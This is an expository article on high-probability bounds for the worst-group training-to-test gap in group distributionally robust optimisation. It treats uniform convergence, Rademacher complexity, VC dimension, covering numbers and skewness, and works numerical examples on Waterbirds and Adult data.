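# How Worst-Group Training Loss Generalises: High-Probability Bounds from Uniform Convergence and Algorithmic Stability

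## Worst-group risk and the gap between training and population values

The worst-group risk of a machine-learning model is its largest expected loss over a list of data distributions, called groups. A group may be a hospital, a dialect, a demographic category, or a pairing of label and background in photographs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, and a model with a low average can still fail on a small group, because that group contributes little to the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead computes the mean training loss in each group and minimises the largest of these means.

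The learner can compute the worst-group loss only on the training data, but the loss on new data is what matters when the model is used. Statistical learning theory bounds the gap between the two, usually by one of two arguments. Uniform convergence bounds the gap simultaneously for every model the learner might have chosen. Algorithmic stability bounds it only for the model that a given training algorithm returns, and relies on that model changing little when one training example changes.

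### Definitions and assumptions

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a widely used test case, from bird photographs. They labelled each bird as a waterbird or a landbird and placed it on a water or land background, usually the matching one. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training examples show waterbirds on land, so a classifier that relies on the background does well on average and badly on those 56.

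In general there are $G$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_G$ over examples $z$ (in classification, an input with its label). A model is a parameter vector $\theta$ from a set $\Theta$, and $\ell(\theta;z)$ is its loss on $z$. For group $g$ the learner holds $n_g$ examples $z_{g,1},\dots,z_{g,n_g}$, drawn independently from $P_g$. The population risk and the empirical risk of the group are

$$R_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\,\ell(\theta;z),\qquad \hat R_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\ell(\theta;z_{g,i}).$$

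The worst-group risk is $R(\theta)=\max_g R_g(\theta)$, and its empirical version is $\hat R(\theta)=\max_g \hat R_g(\theta)$. In practice, group DRO returns a model $\hat\theta$ that minimises $\hat R$.

The generalisation gap of a model is $R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)$, which can be negative. The largest per-group gap is $\max_g|R_g(\theta)-\hat R_g(\theta)|$. The excess worst-group risk of the learned model is $R(\hat\theta)-\min_{\theta\in\Theta}R(\theta)$, the amount by which its worst-group risk exceeds the lowest that any model in the class can achieve. A small gap does not imply a small excess. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input performs about equally badly on training data and new data.

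Nearly all the bounds assume a bounded loss, $0\le\ell(\theta;z)\le B$. The zero–one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, has $B=1$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, grows without limit as the predicted probability of the correct class goes to zero, so *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) clips it at a constant $B$ before proving its results.

Many results also assume that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters:

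$$|\ell(\theta;z)-\ell(\theta';z)|\le L\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2\quad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'\in\Theta\text{ and all }z.$$

If the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters, a small change in the parameters changes the loss on any example only a little. The zero–one loss fails this condition because an arbitrarily small change can flip a prediction. Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, assume a bounded, Lipschitz and convex loss on a bounded parameter set. The bounds derived below for a single fixed model require only the limit $B$ on the loss.

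### Groups and mixtures of groups

Group DRO has a second form that looks more demanding. Let $q=(q_1,\dots,q_G)$ be a vector of non-negative weights that sum to one; the set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. Each $q$ describes a test distribution in which group $g$ has share $q_g$, and a model's risk on that mixture is $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$. The worst mixture is no worse than the worst group:

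$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{G} q_g R_g(\theta)=\max_{g} R_g(\theta).$$

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the left side is at most the right. Putting all the weight on the worst group makes the two equal. For example, with group risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average of 0.19, and no choice of weights gives more than 0.4. Sagawa and colleagues state the same fact in terms of linear programming, where a linear function on the simplex reaches its maximum at a vertex, and each vertex corresponds to a group.

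A guarantee on worst-group risk therefore covers any change in the proportions of the groups, but not changes within a group. The weighted form also suits optimisation. When the loss is convex in $\theta$, training becomes finding a saddle point, a pair of model and weights where changing the model alone cannot lower the weighted loss and changing the weights alone cannot raise it.

Much other work on distributional robustness starts from one distribution and guards against every distribution near it, measuring nearness by, for example, an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*). This set of distributions is infinite, whereas group DRO has a finite list. In *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2026) obtain an excess-risk bound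 of order $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$, with $k_*>1$, for one family of divergence balls. This bound shrinks more slowly than the $n^{-1/2}$ typical for finitely many groups.

### The difference of two maxima

Concentration inequalities apply most easily to one group at a time, but the gap of interest lies between two maxima, and different groups may attain them. An elementary inequality closes the distance. For any numbers $a_1,\dots,a_G$ and $b_1,\dots,b_G$,

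$$\Bigl|\max_g a_g-\max_g b_g\Bigr|\le\max_g|a_g-b_g|.$$

For the proof, let $h$ be an index at which $a$ is largest. Then

$$\max_g a_g-\max_g b_g=a_h-\max_g b_g\le a_h-b_h\le\max_g|a_g-b_g|.$$

Exchanging $a$ and $b$ gives the other sign. With $a_g=R_g(\theta)$ and $b_g=\hat R_g(\theta)$, the inequality shows that the worst-group gap is at most the largest per-group gap. This bound can be far from tight. If two groups have population risks 0.3 and 0.1 but training risks 0.1 and 0.3, each per-group gap is 0.2 in size, but the worst-group gap is zero because both maxima are 0.3.

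Applying the inequality to the group risks of two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ also shows that $R$ is $L$-Lipschitz whenever the loss is.

Control of the gap also gives control of the excess risk. Suppose that no model in $\Theta$ has a per-group gap above $\varepsilon$, and let $\theta^*$ be a model with the smallest worst-group risk. Then

$$R(\hat\theta)\le\hat R(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\le\hat R(\theta^*)+\varepsilon\le R(\theta^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

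The middle step holds because $\hat\theta$ minimises $\hat R$. Sohoni and colleagues prove this as a lemma about perturbed maxima. If errors shift each group's risk by at most $\varepsilon$, the model that minimises the shifted maximum has a true worst-group risk at most $2\varepsilon$ above the lowest possible.

### Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality concerns averages: the mean of many independent bounded quantities rarely lies far from its expectation. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent and take values in $[0,B]$, and $\bar X$ is their mean, then for every $t>0$

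$$\Pr\bigl(\mathbb{E}\bar X-\bar X\ge t\bigr)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{B^2}\right),$$

and the same bound holds for $\bar X-\mathbb{E}\bar X$. Adding the two gives a factor of 2 for deviations in either direction. Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ turns this into a high-probability bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean falls short of its expectation by less than $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. The logarithm is natural here and throughout.

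McDiarmid's inequality covers quantities that are not averages, provided that no single example matters much. Let $f(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be a function of independent examples, and suppose that replacing $z_i$ by any other value changes $f$ by at most $c_i$. Then

$$\Pr\bigl(f-\mathbb{E}f\ge t\bigr)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

An average of quantities in $[0,B]$ has $c_i=B/n$, so the sum in the denominator is $B^2/n$ and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. The more general bound is useful when $f$ is the largest gap over a class of models.

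### The bound for one fixed model

Fix $\theta$ before looking at the data. In group $g$ the losses $\ell(\theta;z_{g,i})$ are then $n_g$ independent numbers in $[0,B]$ with expectation $R_g(\theta)$, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. Allow each group a failure probability of $\delta/G$. By the union bound, the probability that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that at least one of the $G$ inequalities fails is at most $\delta$. This step does not require the groups to be independent of one another. With the inequality for maxima it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

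$$|R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)|\le\max_g|R_g(\theta)-\hat R_g(\theta)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2G/\delta)}{2\min_g n_g}}.$$

With ten groups of 1,000 examples each, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, we have $\log(2G/\delta)=\log 400\approx 5.99$, and the bound is $\sqrt{5.99/2000}\approx 0.055$. With a single group of that size it would be 0.043. The number of groups enters only through a logarithm, so a thousand groups of the same size give 0.073. The size of the groups matters much more. Dividing the original 10,000 examples among 100 groups raises the bound to about 0.20, mostly because each group now has only 100 examples. In Waterbirds, with four groups and 56 examples in the smallest, the bound on the gap in error rate is 0.21, even for a classifier chosen without seeing the data.

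Applying McDiarmid's inequality directly to the maximum gives a looser bound than combining Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound. Replacing one example in group $g$ changes $\hat R_g$, and therefore $\hat R$, by at most $B/n_g$. With equal groups of $n$ examples the sum of squares is $GB^2/n$, so the deviation bound grows with $\sqrt{G}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log G}$. In the example of ten groups, the one-sided bound is 0.122 instead of 0.051. McDiarmid's inequality also bounds the distance of $\hat R(\theta)$ from its own expectation, which is generally not $R(\theta)$.

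### Why the two directions differ

For a fixed model, the training figure tends to be too pessimistic. The maximum is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\max_g\hat R_g(\theta)\ge\max_g\mathbb{E}\,\hat R_g(\theta)=R(\theta).$$

Chance raises some groups' training losses and lowers others', and the largest training loss usually belongs to a group whose loss was raised. Suppose the true error rate is 0.2 in all ten groups of the example. Each training error rate then has a standard deviation of about 0.013, and the largest of the ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above 0.2, so $\hat R$ overstates $R$ by about 0.02 on average. If one group's true error rate is 0.4 and the other nine stay at 0.2, the bias nearly disappears, because that group has the highest training error rate in almost every sample.

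The harmful direction is the other one, where the population risk exceeds the training risk. Let $h$ be the group with the largest population risk for the model $\theta$. The first half of the proof for maxima gives

$$R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)\le R_h(\theta)-\hat R_h(\theta).$$

Only the truly worst group appears on the right. Which group that is depends on $\theta$ and the distributions, not on the sample, so there is nothing to take a union over. One application of the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

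$$R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n_h}}.$$

With 1,000 examples per group, this is about 0.039, whether there are ten groups or ten thousand. Since $h$ is unknown in practice, the safe choice when groups differ in size is to use the smallest $n_g$.

The same shortcut fails in the opposite direction, because the group with the largest training loss depends on the sample, and chance could have raised the training loss of any of the $G$ groups. The bound in that direction therefore keeps its $\log(G/\delta)$ and equals 0.051 in the example. It affects the excess risk because the last step in the chain above requires that $\hat R(\theta^*)$ not be far above $R(\theta^*)$.

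### How the learner obtains the examples

So far, each group's sample size has been fixed in advance. Zhou and Bassily call this the offline setting and give each of the $G$ groups $n=N/G$ of the $N$ examples. Zhang and colleagues let the sample sizes differ between groups, as they do when some groups are harder to sample than others.

Many datasets arise in another way: the learner draws one sample of $N$ examples from a mixture of the groups, and the group sizes are random. Once the group labels are known, the examples within a group are still independent draws from $P_g$, so the bounds above hold with the sizes that actually occurred. Someone who wants to state a guarantee before collecting the data has to bound the smallest group size as well. Sohoni and colleagues do this with Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the count of examples in each group. If the rarest group has population share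 $\pi$, every group has at least

$$\pi N-\sqrt{N\log N}$$

examples with probability at least $1-2G/N^2$. For $N=10{,}000$ and $\pi=0.1$ that guarantees 696 examples where one expects 1,000.

This step requires $N$ to be large relative to $1/\pi$, and common benchmarks are too small. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity photographs with 1,387 blond-haired men as the smallest group, and MultiNLI, a set of 206,175 sentence pairs with 1,521 in the smallest group. If one treats the shares in the data as population shares, the term to subtract is 202 for Waterbirds, 1,398 for CelebA and 1,588 for MultiNLI. Each exceeds the size of the smallest group, so the lower bound on that group's size is negative and guarantees nothing. This happens because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how little the count of a rare event varies. A Chernoff bound does, and it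 still guarantees 34 of the expected 56 waterbirds on land with 95 per cent confidence.

A learner may also be able to sample groups on request. Zhou and Bassily model this with one sample oracle per group, which returns a fresh example from $P_g$ at each request. The learner can then draw more from groups that turn out to be hard, and the natural measure of data use is the total $N$. Because each request may depend on the results of earlier ones, the simple argument for a fixed sample no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues report "subtle dependency issues" in two earlier analyses of such methods.

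### When the data determine the model

The fixed-model bound applies to a validation set that was not used for training or model selection. With 1,000 fresh examples per group, the population worst-group error exceeds the measured error by more than 0.039 with probability at most 5 per cent. The bound does not apply to the training loss of $\hat\theta$, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the terms of the average to be independent with expectation $R_g(\theta)$. Since $\hat\theta$ depends on the training examples, the losses $\ell(\hat\theta;z_{g,i})$ are generally not independent, and their expectation is usually lower than the risk on new data. The group $h$ with the highest population risk under $\hat\theta$ also varies with the training sample.

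In the extreme case, a model memorises every training input with its label and gives the same answer to all other inputs. If inputs never repeat and the two labels are equally common in every group, each group has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.5. The gap of 0.5 is about nine times the limit of 0.055 that the formula would give.

Merely choosing among models by their training error can also widen the gap. Suppose that nine of the ten groups are easy, and that 1,000 candidate models all guess at random on the tenth, with mistakes independent from model to model. Each has a true worst-group error of 0.5. The lowest worst-group training error among them will be about 0.449, so picking that model gives a gap of 0.051, which exceeds the bound of 0.039 that held for any one candidate named in advance. Any one candidate is unlikely to have a training error this far below its true error,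 but the lowest of 1,000 training errors is likely to be that misleading.

In the chain of inequalities for the excess risk, only the first step, from $R(\hat\theta)$ to $\hat R(\hat\theta)$, needs a stronger argument than the fixed-model bound. That bound still covers the last step because the comparison model $\theta^*$ depends only on the distributions, and Zhou and Bassily treat their comparison model in the same way. For the first step, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) uses uniform convergence within each group, followed by a union bound over the groups, while Zhou and Bassily use the stability of a regularised training procedure.

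## Uniform convergence over a model class and all groups

A bound that holds at once for every model in the class also holds for the model the learner picks, however that choice depends on the data. For a finite class the union bound is enough. With $M$ models there are $MG$ pairs of a model and a group. Allowing each pair a failure probability of $\delta/(MG)$ in Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

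$$R(\theta)\le\hat R(\theta)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(MG/\delta)}{2\min_g n_g}}\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

In the example above, with 1,000 candidate models and ten groups of 1,000 examples, the added term is 0.078 at $\delta=0.05$, which exceeds the gap of 0.051 that selection produced. As with a single fixed model, this direction does not need the factor $G$, and a union bound over the 1,000 models alone reduces the term to 0.070.

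Most model classes are infinite, so bounds for them replace $\log M$ with another measure of class size, usually Rademacher complexity, the VC dimension or covering numbers.

### The supremum in one group and Rademacher complexity

For a single group $g$, the largest gap over the class is $\sup_\theta(R_g(\theta)-\hat R_g(\theta))$, where the supremum is the maximum or, if no model attains it, the least upper bound. Replacing one training example changes $\hat R_g(\theta)$ by at most $B/n_g$ for every $\theta$, so it changes the supremum by at most $B/n_g$. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the supremum exceeds its expectation by at most $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n_g)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

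To bound the expectation, imagine a second sample $z'_{g,1},\dots,z'_{g,n_g}$ from the same group. Its average loss has expectation $R_g(\theta)$, and the supremum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the supremum, so

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_\theta\bigl(R_g(\theta)-\hat R_g(\theta)\bigr)\le\mathbb{E}\sup_\theta\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\bigl(\ell(\theta;z'_{g,i})-\ell(\theta;z_{g,i})\bigr).$$

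Swapping $z'_{g,i}$ with $z_{g,i}$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and flips the sign of the $i$-th difference. One can therefore multiply each difference by an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, without changing the right side. Splitting the sum into its two halves then bounds it by $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_g$, where

$$\mathrm{Rad}_g=\mathbb{E}\sup_\theta\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\sigma_i\,\ell(\theta;z_{g,i})$$

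is the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses in group $g$. It measures how closely the losses can follow random noise. A single model has complexity 0. A class that can produce any pattern of mistakes on the sample, such as the memorising models above, has complexity 1/2 under the zero–one loss, because some model errs exactly where the sign is positive. Twice that is 1, and the bound is then useless.

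With a failure probability of $\delta/G$ for each group, the union bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $\theta$,

$$R(\theta)\le\max_g\left[\hat R_g(\theta)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_g+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(G/\delta)}{2n_g}}\right].$$

Each group keeps its own margin here. If the small groups have low training losses, this is tighter than adding the widest margin to $\hat R(\theta)$. For the excess worst-group risk, the comparison model $\theta^*$ needs only the fixed-model bound, so the complexity term enters once:

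$$R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta^*)\le2\max_g\mathrm{Rad}_g+2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2G/\delta)}{2\min_g n_g}}.$$

### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $v$ of a class of two-label classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in all $2^v$ possible ways. For example, classifiers that answer "yes" inside an interval of the real line and "no" outside it have $v=2$, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points yes, no, yes in that order from left to right. Linear classifiers with a threshold in $k$ dimensions have $v=k+1$.

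Sauer's lemma limits the number of different labellings of $n_g\ge v$ points to $(en_g/v)^v$. On a given sample the infinite class therefore behaves like a finite one. Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of a finite set of loss vectors by the square root of the logarithm of its size, and the two together give, for the zero–one loss,

$$2\,\mathrm{Rad}_g\le\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(en_g/v)}{n_g}}.$$

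For the intervals, with ten groups of 1,000 examples each, this is 0.170. The failure-probability term adds 0.051, for a total of 0.22.

### Covering numbers and the factor √(d/n)

Suppose now that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters and that $\Theta$ is a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions. The covering number of $\Theta$ at scale $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of points such that every $\theta\in\Theta$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. It is at most

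$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^d.$$

To see this, choose as many points in $\Theta$ as possible that are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart. These points form an $\varepsilon$-cover, since otherwise we could add another. The balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around them do not overlap and fit inside a ball of radius $r+\varepsilon/2$, so the number of points is at most the volume of the large ball divided by the volume of a small one.

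Apply Hoeffding's inequality to every point of the cover in every group. Moving from any $\theta$ to the nearest point of the cover changes the population risk and the training risk by at most $L\varepsilon$ each. Writing $n$ for the size of the smallest group, we have, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_g\sup_\theta|R_g(\theta)-\hat R_g(\theta)|\le2L\varepsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1+2r/\varepsilon)+\log(2G/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

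Choosing $\varepsilon=B/(L\sqrt n)$ makes the first term $2B/\sqrt n$ and the logarithm $\log(1+2Lr\sqrt n/B)$. The bound is then of order $B\sqrt{d/n}$, up to that logarithm. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of models to check by the same factor, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $d$. This logarithm appears under a square root in the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. The Lipschitz constant has little effect on the bound because it appears only inside the logarithm, and $\log G$ is usually negligible beside the term with $d$.

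With $B=L=r=1$ and ten groups of 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.22 for 10 parameters and 0.52 for 100. For 1,000 parameters it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

Zhou and Liu use a refinement, the entropy integral, which combines covers at all scales. For the ball, it gives a complexity of order $Lr\sqrt{d/n}$. This removes the factor $\log n$, but the complexity now grows linearly in both $L$ and $r$.

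Covers of this kind do not suit the zero–one loss, as Zhou and Liu show with the class of intervals. Any two different intervals disagree at some input, so the largest difference between their loss functions is 1. If that difference is used as the distance, no finite set covers the class at a scale below 1/2, although its VC dimension is only 2.

### Linear predictors of bounded norm

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the method of counting, and some classes avoid it. Let a predictor compute the score $\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|_2\le W$, and let every input satisfy $\|x\|_2\le X$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best $w$ for a given set of signs points along $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so the Rademacher complexity of the scores is

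$$\frac{W}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_ix_i\Bigr\|_2\le\frac{W}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i\|_2^2}\le\frac{WX}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ average to zero. The dimension does not appear in the bound. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\langle w,x\rangle)$ for labels $y=\pm1$, changes by no more than the score $\langle w,x\rangle$ does. By Talagrand's contraction inequality, applying such a function cannot increase the complexity, so $WX/\sqrt n$ also bounds the complexity of the losses.

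For ten groups of 1,000 examples each with $W=X=1$, where the loss limit is $B=2$, the resulting margin is 0.17 in any dimension, while the covering argument gives 0.97 for the same class in 100 dimensions.

Zhou and Liu use covers to bound the complexity of linear classifiers, and their bound contains $\sqrt d$. In their experiments, generalisation becomes harder as $d$ grows. They drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution, so the input vectors have length about $\sqrt d$ and the norm-based bound also grows like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The experiments therefore do not favour one bound over the other.

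### Mixtures of groups and skewness

The bounds so far treat each group separately. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) bounds the risk on mixtures directly. In federated learning, many devices hold the data and jointly train one model, and the mixture of devices that will later use the model is unknown. The learner therefore minimises the largest risk over a set $Q$ of weight vectors $q$, which is group DRO if $Q$ is the whole simplex.

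Their weighted Rademacher complexity gives each example the weight it has in the mixture:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(q)=\mathbb{E}\sup_\theta\sum_{g=1}^G\frac{q_g}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\sigma_{g,i}\,\ell(\theta;z_{g,i}).$$

The skewness of $q$ compares the mixture with the shares $n_g/N$ of the groups in the training data:

$$s(q)=\sum_{g=1}^G\frac{q_g^2}{n_g/N}=1+\chi^2\!\left(q\,\Big\|\,\frac{n_1}{N},\dots,\frac{n_G}{N}\right),$$

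where $\chi^2(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_g(p_g-p'_g)^2/p'_g$ is the chi-squared divergence. The proof first fixes $q$. Replacing one example in group $g$ changes the weighted training risk by at most $q_gB/n_g$, and the squares of these amounts sum to $B^2s(q)/N$, which goes into McDiarmid's inequality. A union bound then runs over a finite cover $Q_\varepsilon$, chosen so that every $q\in Q$ has a neighbour in it with $\sum_g|q_g-q'_g|\le\varepsilon$. Moving to that neighbour changes the population and training risks by at most $B\varepsilon$ together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\theta$,

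$$\max_{q\in Q}\sum_gq_gR_g(\theta)\le\max_{q\in Q}\sum_gq_g\hat R_g(\theta)+2\max_{q\in Q}\mathrm{Rad}(q)+B\varepsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{\max_{q\in Q}s(q)}{2N}\log\frac{|Q_\varepsilon|}{\delta}}.$$

The ratio $N/s(q)$ acts as an effective sample size. If the mixture has the same group shares as the training data, the skewness is 1 and the effective sample size is $N$, as in ordinary learning. If the mixture consists of group $g$ alone, the skewness is $N/n_g$ and the effective sample size is $n_g$, the number of examples from that group. The largest skewness over the whole simplex is therefore $N/\min_g n_g$. Mohri and colleagues give $\max_g 1/n_g$ for this case, which lacks the factor $N$. Their definition gives the value above, as does the sum in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020).

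Covering the weights is wasteful for the whole simplex, because the logarithm of the cover's size grows roughly in proportion to $G$. The worst mixture is always a single group, so the $G$ vertices suffice, with $\varepsilon=0$, and the bound reduces to the one from the separate groups. The weighted version is more useful when the learner can rule out extreme mixtures, because averaging over several groups lets their independent sampling errors partly cancel. A separate bound for each group does not account for this cancellation.

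### Very unequal groups

Mohri and colleagues tested their method on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They split the 32,561 training examples into 413 people with a doctorate and 32,148 without. The table gives the effective sample size, calculated from the definition of skewness, for several mixtures of the two groups.

| Share of doctorates in the mixture | Skewness | Effective sample size |
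|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (as in the data) | 1.0 | 32,561 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 20,239 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 1,631 |
| 100% | 78.8 | 413 |

A guarantee only for mixtures with up to 10 per cent doctorates preserves most of the data's value, but a guarantee for the worst group reduces the effective sample size to 413.

For a class with VC dimension 10, such as linear classifiers on nine features with a threshold, and $\delta=0.05$, the margin between training error and true error is 0.083 for people without a doctorate and 0.545 for people with one. The VC term accounts for 0.478 of the 0.545. The margin on the worst-group error is also 0.545 unless the training errors differ greatly. Collecting a million more examples of people without a doctorate would barely change it. Adding another 413 people with a doctorate would lower it to 0.41, and lowering it to 0.083 would require as many people with a doctorate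 as there are now without one.

These margins are much wider than the effects the method is meant to produce. On test data, averaged over 50 runs, logistic regression reached 71.5 per cent accuracy on people with a doctorate when trained on the worst-group loss, compared with 69.6 per cent when trained on the pooled data.

The bound is this wide partly because examples from one group never count as evidence about another. This is unavoidable when the groups are unrelated, but it makes the bound too pessimistic when they share most of their structure. Mohri and colleagues write that skewness also appears in a lower bound, but leave that result to a later version of the paper.

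They conclude that when there are many small groups, it can be better to merge them into clusters before training. They also conclude that the learner can subtract $\mu\,\chi^2(q\,\|\,n_1/N,\dots,n_G/N)$, with $\mu\ge0$, from the objective to penalise group weights $q$ that differ from the groups' shares of the data. This penalty increases the effective sample size but weakens the protection of the smallest groups.

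### Random group sizes and uncertain group labels

When the group sizes are random, Sohoni and colleagues combine uniform convergence within each group with their lower bound on the sizes. If the rarest group has population share $\pi$ and $N$ is large enough, group DRO has an excess worst-group risk of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\pi N}}$$

with high probability. The expected size of the rarest group, $\pi N$, thus takes the place of the smallest $n_g$. In the earlier example, with 696 examples guaranteed and 1,000 expected, relying on the guaranteed size widens the margin by about a fifth. Their rate does not display $d$. The covering argument brings in a factor $\sqrt d$, which one can ignore only while the model class stays fixed as the data grow.

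A small generalisation gap does not help a learner who minimises the wrong quantity. Sohoni and colleagues prove that for some distributions, ordinary training on all the data yields a worst-group risk at least $\log(1/\pi)/\log C$ times the smallest attainable, up to sampling error, where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes and $\pi=0.01$, the factor is 6.6. Mohri and colleagues give a similar example with two groups. In one group the label is always 1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Minimising the average cross-entropy over the two groups assigns label 1 a probability of 3/4, which gives a worst-group loss of 0.84, whereas a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69. Even infinite data would not remove this difference.

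Wrong group labels also cause an error that more data cannot remove. Sohoni and colleagues study a learner that knows the group of only a few examples and predicts it for the rest. If the predictor errs on at most a fraction $r$ of each group, the excess risk is of order

$$\frac{r}{\pi}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi N}},$$

up to logarithms. The error rate is divided by $\pi$ because misplaced examples from the large groups can make up much of what the learner takes to be the small one. With $m$ labelled examples for training the predictor, the guarantee becomes $1/(\pi\sqrt m)$, which is weaker than the $1/\sqrt{\pi m}$ for group DRO on the labelled examples alone. In their experiments the comparison went the other way. They suggest that the predictor's mistakes were close to random, whereas the bound allows for mistakes that fall on the most damaging examples.

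### The order of the union bounds

With finitely many groups and a finite cover of the models, the order of the two union bounds does not matter. The number of events is the number of groups times the size of the cover, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The order needs more care when the maximising side has infinitely many choices. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, the groups are unknown, and the maximising side picks a function that reweights the examples, increasing the density of any example by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$.

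The proof in its appendix first fixes a model and bounds its risk under all permitted reweightings at once. It does so with a PAC-Bayes inequality, which bounds an average over a probability distribution on functions and charges for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from one chosen in advance, called the prior. The permitted divergence $K$ takes the place of $\log G$. If the prior were uniform over $G$ groups, for example, the divergence of a single group from it would be exactly $\log G$. The second step is a union bound over a cover of the models. For a sample of $N$ examples, this gives an excess risk of at most a constant times

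$$\frac{B}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)+(d+1)\log(L^2N/K)+\log N}{2N-1}}.$$

The term has $d+1$ instead of $d$ because the objective has one extra parameter, a threshold on the loss. This order is difficult because the PAC-Bayes margin for a single model cannot be made arbitrarily small, so the proof has to show that the margin shrinks faster than the cover grows.

The bound for unknown groups scales as $1/(\alpha\sqrt N)$, compared with $1/\sqrt{\alpha N}$ for known groups of share at least $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.01$, the first is ten times as large.

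### A continuum of choices for the maximising side

In a general minimax problem the learner minimises $\Phi(\theta)=\max_{y\in Y}F(\theta,y)$, called the primal function, where $F$ is an expected loss and $y$ ranges over a convex set. The training version is

$$\hat\Phi(\theta)=\max_{y\in Y}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(\theta,y;z_i).$$

For a fixed $y$, the expression inside the maximum is an average of independent terms, but $\hat\Phi$ is not, because the maximising $y$ depends on the whole sample. A union bound handles this dependence when there are finitely many groups, and for a continuum of groups one can cover $Y$ as well as $\Theta$. If $Y$ has $d'$ dimensions and $f$ is bounded and Lipschitz in both arguments, the gap between $\Phi$ and $\hat\Phi$ is of order $\sqrt{(d+d')/n}$, up to logarithms.

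The gradient of the worst-group loss is harder to control than its value. If two groups have nearly equal risks, a sampling error of 0.01 can change which of them has the higher training loss. The maximum then moves by only about 0.01, but its gradient jumps from one group's gradient to the other's. This matters for neural networks because training on a nonconvex loss is usually guaranteed to reach only a point where the gradient is small.

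*Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2022) bounds the expected largest difference between the population and training gradients of the primal function. It assumes that $f$ is concave in $y$ and smooth, meaning that its gradient is Lipschitz. If $f$ is strongly concave in $y$, meaning that its downward curvature is at least some fixed positive amount, each $\theta$ has a single maximising $y$. The training and population maximisers are then about $1/\sqrt n$ apart, and the difference in gradients is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the smoothness constant to the strong-concavity constant. The proof covers $\Theta$ as before, but uses a stability argument to bound the distance between the two maximisers.

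If $f$ is merely concave, there may be several maximisers, and the primal function may have kinks. The proof then smooths the primal function and adds a small quadratic penalty on $y$, which makes the maximiser unique. The penalty must shrink as $n$ grows, and the rate slows to $(d/n)^{1/4}$. Halving the error then takes about sixteen times as much data, instead of four times as in the strongly concave case.

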